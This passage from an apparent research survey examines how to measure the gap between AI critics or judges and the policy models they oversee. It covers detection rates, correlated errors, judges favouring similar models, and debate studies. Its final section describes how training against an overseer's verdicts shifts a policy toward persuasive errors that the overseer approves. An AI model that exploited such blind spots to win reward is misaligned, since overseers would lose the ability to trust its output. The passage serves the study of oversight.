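Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. The pattern also appears in another model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

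ARC Prize defends both harnesses, because one compares models under equal conditions and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's features. For oversight, the more useful score comes from the set-up the overseer will work in. Memory between requests, for example, may matter much more to a critic that follows an agent for hours than to one that reads one short answer at a time.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder and then programs to simulate combat and moving patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An oversight experiment needs to measure this combined performance for both the critic and the policy, because a policy that can run code may be much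 stronger than it is without tools.

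## Why some hold that no single number describes the gap

Each of the definitions so far lets a researcher place two models on one scale. Some researchers object to any single scale. An overseer has to catch errors where the policy makes them, and an average can't show whether it does. The quantity that matters is

undetected errors = sum over task types of (share of tasks × policy error rate × (1 − detection rate)).

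This gives the share of all tasks on which the policy is wrong and the overseer doesn't notice. Suppose there are two equally common types of task. The policy gets 2% of the first type wrong and 30% of the second. Two critics with the same average detection rate then give very different results:

| | Detection rate, first type | Detection rate, second type | Average | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
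| Critic 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 7.6% of tasks |
| Critic 2 | 50% | 90% | 70% | 2.0% of tasks |

With critic 1, the share of answers that contain an undetected error is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 7.6%. Someone who knew only that the policy is wrong 16% of the time on average, and that each critic misses 30% of errors on average, would expect 0.16 × 0.30 = 4.8% for both critics.

One number can separate these critics, namely the share of this policy's errors that each one catches, which is 52.5% for critic 1 and 87.5% for critic 2. But that number belongs to the pairing. If the policy's two error rates were swapped, the critics' figures would swap too. A *capability profile*, which lists a model's scores by kind of task or kind of error, lets a researcher work out the result for either policy. (A full account would also need a second sum for false alarms, and weights for errors that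 do more harm than others.)

### Which errors get past a critic

Critics' scores vary a good deal by kind of error. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice flaws in requests that include images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 35.4 out of 100 overall, but 85.4 when the request was beyond its abilities and 13.8 when the flaw was an error of expression. The flaws are in users' requests, so these scores don't directly measure how well a model finds flaws in a policy's answers.

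*HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that check citations. Three models caught 92% to 100% of the fake references in an adversarial set, but only 66% to 73% of those generated by a language model. A developer who tested a critic only on the adversarial set would think it nearly perfect, but it would miss more than a quarter of the kind of fake a policy is likely to produce.

How well a model detects errors can depend more on what produced them than on their subject. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and models could tell real from synthetic images of legal evidence, such as receipts and damaged clothing. On average, four models detected 5.9% of the fakes made by one strong image generator, but more than half of those from the two generators whose fakes were easiest to detect. Each model's accuracy varied about half as much across the ten kinds of evidence as across generators,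 so breaking accuracy down only by kind of evidence would have missed the larger difference.

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked each other's answers to more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Errors were harder to detect when a stronger model had written the answers. A critic's detection rate can therefore fall when the policy improves, even if the critic hasn't changed.

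*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) extends this reasoning to individual errors, giving each its own chance of being missed. A critic may do very well on random errors and badly on those its policy tends to make, so it has to be tested on the policy's own errors. Whether the chance of a miss varies between errors also determines how much repeated checks help. If a critic has an independent 30% chance of missing each error on each check, three checks leave 2.7% of errors undetected, but if it always misses the same 30%, three checks still leave 30%.

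### A measure of shared mistakes

Two models can have the same accuracy and fail on different questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure how far models' mistakes overlap. They started from an older measure called error consistency:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Error consistency corrects for this chance agreement, because otherwise any two accurate models would look alike. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91% of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

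Goel and colleagues made two changes and called the result CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong answers, and CAPA does not. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two would pick the same option if each picked according to its probabilities. With n options per question, chance agreement is

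p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (n − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. With four options and an average of 0.7 for both models, that comes to 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12 ÷ 0.48, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more often than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

### Judges that favour similar models

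Goel and colleagues examined nine judge models. On 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, each judge decided without an answer key whether other models' written answers were correct. The researchers measured similarity separately, applying CAPA to multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

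A judge's favouritism can come from shared errors rather than taste. Without an answer key, a judge relies on its own answer, so it approves a wrong answer that it would have given itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating matters for oversight by a weaker judge, because a policy that is more accurate than its judge will lose marks for correct answers.

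*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise found that a model accepted another model's mistakes more readily when their answers were more alike. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from being checked by a model from another family.

Dissimilarity between the models seems to help in training as well. Goel and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The strong model gained more on tasks where its mistakes overlapped less with its weak supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). Some of the gain came from questions that the weak model got right but the strong model got wrong even when trained on correct labels.

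Calling the supervisor "weak" hides that it had knowledge the strong model lacked. This complicates performance gap recovered (PGR), which takes the strong model trained on correct labels as the ceiling. Compared with the untrained strong model, the supervisor was 4.1 points better, the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels was 7.4 points better, and the strong model trained on correct labels was 11.2 points better. A model that also learned everything the supervisor alone had knowledge of would be 14.1 points better. PGR calculated from these averages is 46% with the usual ceiling and 33% with the higher one.

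All of this evidence is correlational, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. To show that similarity causes these effects, someone would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those in its group from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty did not explain it. Replacing a judge with a more capable one could therefore help less than the new judge's accuracy suggests.

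Those were open models answering multiple-choice questions, and newer evidence on leading commercial models is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge which of two answers is better. On RewardBench, a set of such pairs, the commercial judges were more accurate than the open ones, but errors had an average correlation of 0.42 even between commercial judges from different companies, compared with 0.07 between a commercial judge and an open one. On a second dataset, about safety, the commercial judges were hardly more accurate. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still shared more errors than the open judges did, but Google's did not.

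A weaker judge may thus catch some errors that a stronger one would miss because it makes the same errors as the policy. Whether that makes up for the weaker judge's lower accuracy depends on the sum at the start of this section.

Overlapping errors also limit what a panel can do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine model judges had a mean correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes they are worth is

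9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers, alone and in pairs, on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. A fresh session of Opus 4.6 and a reviewer from another company, GPT-5.4, did not differ significantly in overall score. But the same-model reviewer did better on code, and reviewers from other companies did better on documents. One same-model review combined with one from another company's model matched 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two same-model reviews.

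The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from diversity, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

### Scoring models on many abilities

A broader kind of profile describes a model's abilities in general. The most detailed attempt, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), sets out 18 scales covering abilities such as logical reasoning, fields such as natural science, and sources of difficulty such as how unusual a question is. Each scale rates a question's demands from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

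A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike an average score, this figure shouldn't fall just because someone adds more hard questions to the test. A model's abilities also explain why it fails particular questions. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

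The 15 models tested ranked differently on different abilities. Larger models knew more, while models trained to reason at length, even some small ones, were better at logic, picking out relevant information and answering questions about what other people believe. A small reasoning model could therefore follow an argument better than a large policy model but know less about the subject. An experimenter needs to know both differences, and calling the small model "weaker" or "stronger" would leave them out.

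The ratings also predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues measured how often a predictor scores a question the model solves above one it fails, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Their predictor reached 84% on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A forecast based on a model's average accuracy is the same for every question, so it does no better than guessing.

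Like the benchmarks behind general scores, these scales measure how well a model answers questions, not how well it finds faults, so a critic would need a separate profile for fault-finding.

### People and models as judges of the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with the models that often replace them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technical topics, and each pair had one true and one false statement. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only funded research into them and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated over three rounds, each arguing for a different statement. The judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

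In an appendix, Carro and colleagues argue that every experiment with debaters and judges relies on an imperfect stand-in for the gap between people and future systems, and they combine three kinds of evidence to define the gap in their own. Their human judges were not experts, their model judges ranked below Claude Opus 4.5 on leaderboards, and each judge's accuracy before the debate directly measured what that judge already knew. They prefer leaderboards to hiding a text from the judge because leaderboards are a broader measure. They do not report how accurate the debaters were, because a debater assigned the false statement has to argue convincingly against its own knowledge. By their account, the gap was largest for people and small open models and smallest for commercial models.

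Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among a separate set of participants who took part in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence-weighted votes by groups of three did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% after debate.

The results for commercial models were mixed. The table covers judges to whom the researchers had given no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns convert the published percentages into numbers of verdicts:

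| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
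| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started within half a point of each other, but GPT-5.2's score then rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. The rise was statistically significant (p = .044), but the fall was not (p = .068) and may be due to chance.

The models are hard to compare with people because the two groups started at different levels of accuracy. People began below the 50% expected from guessing, while the commercial models already answered most questions correctly. Even the small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, started at 68% to 74%, so in skill at the task, people were by far the weakest judges in the study.

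That difference alone could account for much of the contrast. A judge that started at 85.3%, like Claude Sonnet 4, and then corrected 35% of its wrong choices and abandoned 11% of its right ones, as people did, would finish at about 81.5%. It would drop nearly four points because it had so many more right choices to lose. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right choices at almost the same rate as people, though it corrected fewer wrong ones. Three of the other models corrected a larger share of their errors than people did. These shares are calculated from few wrong choices, and a well-informed judge's errors may be harder to correct, but the results don't support a general claim that models fail to learn from debate.

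All three small open models lost accuracy, and the drop was significant for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. An experimenter who used this model in place of a person would partly be measuring its bias toward the first argument.

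Carro and colleagues also tried to lower the models' starting accuracy by instructing half the judges to hold a false belief about the general topic and the other half a true one. This produced averages near 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's average combined 97.0% with a true belief and 3.5% with a false one, whereas people who held such beliefs started at 61.7% and 20.0%. Among judges with false beliefs, accuracy after the debate rose to 44.4% for people and 20.2% for Gemini, but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. The instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept a false belief may only have been following its instructions.

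Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap is neither very small nor very large, a pattern they also see in the results of Kenton and colleagues. But people and small open models both had large gaps in their ranking, and debate helped the people but hurt the small models, so the size of the gap alone does not explain both results. Carro and colleagues accept that people and models differ in more than capability, and they did not vary the gap directly.

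The study is therefore weak evidence that a model can't stand in for a person, but better evidence that a low leaderboard rank doesn't make a model a suitable substitute. A more direct test would use model judges that know as little as the people do about the same questions and haven't been told what to believe.

### The case for keeping one number

Building a profile takes a lot of expert checking. To estimate a detection rate for one type of task to within about ten percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 100 wrong answers on tasks of that type. Experts have to check about 330 answers to find that many if the policy gets 30% of the tasks wrong, and 5,000 if it gets 2% wrong. They must repeat this for every type.

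Even large collections of test questions have gaps. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated 16,108 questions, but only about 300 tested social understanding. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), all 19,535 test items required language, but 97% required it only at the two lowest levels, so they are little help in telling which model handles difficult language best. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) fills such gaps with predicted scores and labels them as such. This saves work but leaves part of the profile unmeasured.

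The formula reduces the burden somewhat. In the example at the start, the policy so rarely gets the first type of task wrong that this type can add at most 1% to the undetected errors, even if the critic catches nothing. A rough estimate is enough there unless the rare errors are especially harmful.

Researchers also don't agree on how to divide up ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use 18 scales, and the workplace study uses eight. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes ten faculties, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) has ten components with equal weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90% on processing speed earns nine points out of 100 for it even if it can't store any new memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although the theory behind such lists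 comes from human psychology, the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines are choices that researchers need to disclose.

This freedom makes false discoveries more likely. If two equally good critics each catch 70% of errors and are compared on 20 types of task, with 50 errors in each type, they will differ by 18 percentage points or more on about one type by chance alone. A researcher who looks through enough task types will find one in which the favoured critic seems clearly better.

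Single numbers are also easier to compare across studies. If two experiments each report a ten-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, readers can at least compare those gaps, which they couldn't do with two profiles that use different categories. Benchmark scores share a large common factor, so a profile adds little when the judge is far below the policy in general capability.

Shared scales would make profiles easier to compare, and a few categories may be enough. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted success about as well as the full set. Researchers running an oversight experiment could choose a few types of error before looking at the results, based on where the policy is known to fail, and report the undetected errors of each type along with the total. The total is also a single number, but it describes only one critic checking one policy on one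 mix of tasks.

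## Whether a better solver is a better critic

Measuring how well a critic checks answers requires expert labels, while solve rates for most models are already public. Researchers therefore often use a solve rate, or a general score built from many solve rates, to decide which of two models is the stronger critic. This is sound only if better solvers are also better critics.

There is reason to expect a better solver to be a better critic, because a model that can solve a problem can check someone else's answer by working out its own and comparing the two. But some checks take much less skill than solving the problem does. For example, one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

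### What a solve rate predicts

Across many models, the two abilities do rise together. Zhou and colleagues compared the solve rates of their 15 models with their accuracy as checkers, giving right and wrong answers equal weight. Over all problems in a field, checking accuracy rose with solve rate, in mathematics almost in a straight line. The pattern changed when they sorted the problems by difficulty, which they defined as the average solve rate of the 15 models:

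- On problems of medium difficulty (an average solve rate of 40% to 50%), the correlation between solving and checking was above 0.9.
- On hard problems (10% to 30%), checking accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. In the other fields it hardly rose at all.
- On easy problems (80% to 90%), it rose steadily until the checker's own solve rate reached about 90%, and steeply after that.

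A solve rate is thus least informative about checking on hard problems, where an overseer's help matters most.

The checkers' written reasoning suggests why solving and checking are linked. Many checkers solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a checker that got the problem wrong would reject a correct answer. On the harder problems, 39% of false alarms contained a mistake in the checker's own solution.

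*When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found that better solvers were more accurate checkers, but it proposes a different measure of a checker's usefulness. Suppose a policy keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. The improvement this brings, in the long run, is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − policy's solve rate.

If the policy is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then the checker accepts 66 of every 100 answers. Of those 66, 54 are right, which is 82%, a gain of 22 points. Measured by this gain, better solvers were no more useful than worse ones at checking their own answers, probably because reasoning models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A reasoning model's solve rate therefore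 includes some of its skill at checking.

Gains also depended on the kind of task, and were larger in logic and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

Individual models can be far from the trend. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between how many engineering problems 14 models solved and how many flawed problems they rejected. Yet GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. The flaws were in the questions, so this only partly tests what a critic does.

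In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026), a maths tutor based on GPT-4 solved some problems but couldn't find the first error in another solution to the same problem. It also failed to solve some problems but correctly judged a solution to be free of errors. The second kind of case is weaker evidence of skill, because a checker that tends to approve solutions will get error-free ones right without understanding them.

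### The policy's strength matters as well

A checker's detection rate can fall steeply as the policy gets stronger. On the maths problems used by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models' errors were easier to detect because these models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. GPT-4o's advantage as a checker over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank when the policy was strong, because both missed most of the errors.

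The same thing happens when tests do the checking instead of a model. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models almost always had a larger share of their wrong programs pass a fixed set of tests, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Every model faced the same tests, so the difference must come from the errors themselves. Relying on a policy's explanations raises a similar problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that the most accurate models, of the seven tested, tended to give the least help in telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because of how they justified their wrong answers.

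These results support measuring the policy's solve rate, since it predicts how hard the policy's mistakes will be to find. They give less support for using the critic's solve rate, particularly when the critic and the policy are the same model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after a correction for how lenient each model was.

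### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested three of their five pairs of models on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and the other two on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where an answer must match a hidden grid exactly. The judge always saw the problem and the policy's answer. What else it saw depended on the condition:

- In *opening-only consultancy*, it saw nothing more.
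- In *consultancy*, it also read two rounds of the policy's arguments for its own answer.
- In *opening-only debate*, it saw the answer and the critic's first assessment, which could agree or disagree with the policy.
- In *debate*, it also read two rounds of argument from both the policy and the critic.

The table gives each model's solve rate and the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, with 95% confidence intervals:

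| Policy and critic | Judge | Task | Difference in solve rate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | 8.5 points | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | 8.7 points | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | 13.2 points | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Puzzles | 31.7 points | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
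| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Puzzles | 50.0 points | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |

On code, a large gain accompanied the narrowest gap, and there was no gain at the widest. The two very wide gaps accompanied large gains, but both occurred on the puzzles, so the task could explain those gains. A gap between critic and policy can't explain the pattern either, because the same model played both roles in every pair.

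The critic helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, these approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while false alarms barely changed. The rebuttals after the critic's first assessment made no measurable difference.

More text alone did not have this effect. On code, Elasky and colleagues also tried adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer. The second consultant made no clear difference to the larger Qwen pair's score and lowered the smaller pair's by 5.6 points.

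### Comparing the critic with the judge

All of the critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, with solve rates of 60% to 74% and correct verdicts 76% to 91% of the time. This generator-verifier gap doesn't explain the gains by itself, because it compares each critic with itself and not with the judge. A critic that reliably finds errors adds nothing if the judge would have found the same ones.

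The critic-judge gap does include the judge. It is the critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 in opening-only consultancy, where the judge has no help. The approximate gaps below are calculated from the published rates of right and wrong verdicts. The last column is the gain from adding only the critic's first assessment:

| Critic and judge | Generator-verifier gap (accuracy) | Critic-judge gap (macro-F1) | Gain from first assessment (macro-F1) |
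|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 16 | 19 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 28 | 16 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 18 | 12 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 11 | 1 | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 12 | −6 | −1.6 |

Ranking the pairs by critic-judge gap gives the same order as ranking them by gain, and the gaps are close in size to the gains. In the successful pairs, judges that had seen the critic's assessment scored within three points of the critic, so they had in effect adopted its verdicts.

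The match is close partly because the critic-judge gap and the gain both subtract the unaided judge's score, so anything that lowers that score raises both. The generator-verifier gap also predicted success better than Elasky and colleagues suggest. It was at least 16 points in the successful pairs and at most 12 in the others, so a cut-off between those values would have separated them too. Five pairs are too few to rule it out as a predictor.

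Another weakness of the generator-verifier gap is that it depends on how many errors there are to catch as well as on the critic's skill at catching them. A critic that approved all of its own answers would be right exactly as often as it solved the problems, so its gap would be zero. Pandit and colleagues found that three models judged more of the steps in their own maths solutions correctly than they had written correctly. This shows only that the models caught more bad steps than they wrongly flagged good ones, though the researchers took it as a hopeful sign for weaker checkers.

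A model that does much better when choosing among candidate answers than when answering alone may be a weak solver. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured this gap on questions about videos and found that the better a model was at answering alone, the less it gained from seeing the candidates.

The strongest support for the critic-judge gap comes from a rerun in which Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge, from Qwen3.5-35B to Qwen3.5-122B, which was already the policy and critic. The judge's score in consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while its score in debate stayed at about 83, so debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The better judge gained less from the same critic, as expected if the benefit depends on the critic-judge gap. The remaining gain was statistically significant even though one model now played all three roles.

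### Whether the judge checks the criticism

Elasky and colleagues' second condition is that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the three successful pairs, judges did some of their own checking in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. In the other two, they checked much less once a critic was involved. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

One of the successes involved a program that has to build a tree from *n* nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total, or report that no such tree exists. The whole tree has size *n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes is the root of a subtree of size at least 1, so the total can't be less than 2*n* − 1. The policy's code ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no fault and approved the program.

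The critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge worked it out again and tried three nodes with a total of 3, which the policy's code accepts. The resulting tree has a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) points out that the judge only had to check one lower bound and trace one small example, which didn't require becoming an expert programmer.

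In one failure from the gpt-oss pair, the policy's program printed 4 when the input was 0, although the correct answer was 1. The critic identified this case but said the program would print 0. Tracing three lines of code would have shown the judge that the critic was wrong about the output but right that the program failed. Instead, the judge wrote a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

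These cases make the second condition plausible, but the overall results don't show that it is necessary. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so their effects can't be separated, and a judge that only copied the critic would have done about as well as the successful judges. Checking should matter most when the critic is wrong. On code, critics objected to a correct program in 3% to 11% of all cases, often after tracing it incorrectly. The rates of checking are also uncertain, because Claude Opus classified the judges' reasoning and nobody compared its labels with human labels.

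### Prompts and a possible threshold

The size of debate's gain over consultancy depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to distrust the policy's defence of its answer and to test the program themselves. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 in consultancy but only from 83.3 to 84.7 in debate. This halved the gain to 7.3 points, which they regard as the more reliable estimate. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

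The simpler prompt had the opposite effect on the gpt-oss judge. Its scores fell, partly because it returned more verdicts in an unreadable format. A critic-judge gap therefore depends on the prompts as well as the models, and a researcher who changes either prompt needs to measure it again.

The split may instead depend on how capable the judge is. The three successful pairs were the most capable ones, and Elasky and colleagues write that debate helped when the judge was "above a capabilities threshold". Solve rates can't test this explanation, because the judges worked on two tasks of very different difficulty. If it is right, a judge's general capability score might predict whether a critic helps, but the gap between judge and policy would not.

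A threshold alone doesn't explain why debate helped less when the Qwen judge became stronger. Both explanations could be partly true, since a judge may benefit only if it is able enough to follow a criticism and less accurate than the critic. An experiment could distinguish them by giving gpt-oss-20B criticism from a more accurate critic. If its verdicts improved, the original critic would have been the problem.

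### A critic that solves 40% of the problems

In the AIME test by Jin and colleagues, criticism from a model with a 40% solve rate helped the policy solve two more problems. This seems to show that a critic can help even when it is a much worse solver than the policy, but the advantage disappeared when the policy had two or four attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed. It then scored 81.7% with or without the critic.

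Two other benchmarks, on which Phi-4-mini criticised the larger Phi-4, allow a closer look. One was GPQA Diamond, the science test, and the other was IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Condition | IFEval, 1 attempt | IFEval, 16 attempts | GPQA, 1 attempt | GPQA, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
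| No revision | 61.6% | 77.8% | 50.5% | 83.8% |
| Revision with a critique of each answer | 72.1% | 90.8% | 52.0% | 90.4% |
| Revision with the "best" critique | 73.8% | 90.9% | 51.5% | 92.4% |
| Revision with a random critique | 71.3% | 88.5% | 52.0% | 87.4% |
| Revision with the "worst" critique | 68.3% | 88.0% | 51.5% | 83.3% |

For the last three rows, Jin and colleagues chose one critique per task and used it for every attempt. Where possible, the "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

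On IFEval, even the worst critiques raised the score from 61.6% to 68.3%, almost two thirds of the gain from ordinary critiques. The labels mean little with one attempt, because there was only one critique to choose from. But with 16 attempts, the worst critiques still gave 10 of the 13 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from a second try at the answer. It's unclear how much, because these two benchmarks had no condition in which the policy revised without a critique.

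The science questions give better evidence that the content of a critique matters. With 16 attempts, the worst critiques left the policy's score no higher than it was without revision, while the best raised it by almost nine points. But identifying the best critiques required the answer key, which an overseer wouldn't have.

The same reservation applies to training. Jin and colleagues used an answer key to help filter the weak critic's suggestions, keeping a critique for training only if the policy's revised answer was correct and the critique itself was relevant and useful. The policy's average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval. On a set of GPQA questions, a smaller Qwen policy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round.

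*Critique-RL* (2025) likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter critic, trained specifically to criticise, could improve a 72-billion-parameter policy, though by less than it improved smaller policies. In both studies, the stronger model receives the criticism and can ignore suggestions it recognises as bad, which a weak judge is less able to do.

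## Whether the gap holds still while the policy is trained

A detection rate measures how often an overseer catches one policy's errors at one moment. If the policy is then trained with the overseer's verdicts as the reward, its errors shift towards those the overseer approves.

Suppose a policy is right 70% of the time, and the overseer approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Training then shifts the policy's errors to a kind that the overseer approves 90% of the time:

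| Out of 100 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Wrong and approved | 6 | 27 |
| All approved answers | 72.5 | 93.5 |
| Wrong answers as a share of those approved | 8% | 29% |

The policy still solves 70% of the problems and the overseer hasn't changed, so the gap between them in size, general score or solve rate is the same as before. But the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 10%, and the reward has risen by 21 points, which looks like progress to anyone without an answer key.

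The shift can start from a few errors. The overseer's 20% approval rate for wrong answers might be an average over careless errors, which it approves 10% of the time, and persuasive ones, which it approves 90% of the time. In that case, one wrong answer in eight is persuasive. On problems the policy can't solve, persuasive errors earn the most reward. If the policy learned to imitate its approved answers to those problems, the share of its errors that are persuasive would grow from 12.5% to 56% after one round and 92% after two.

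### Fixed checkers and rising error rates

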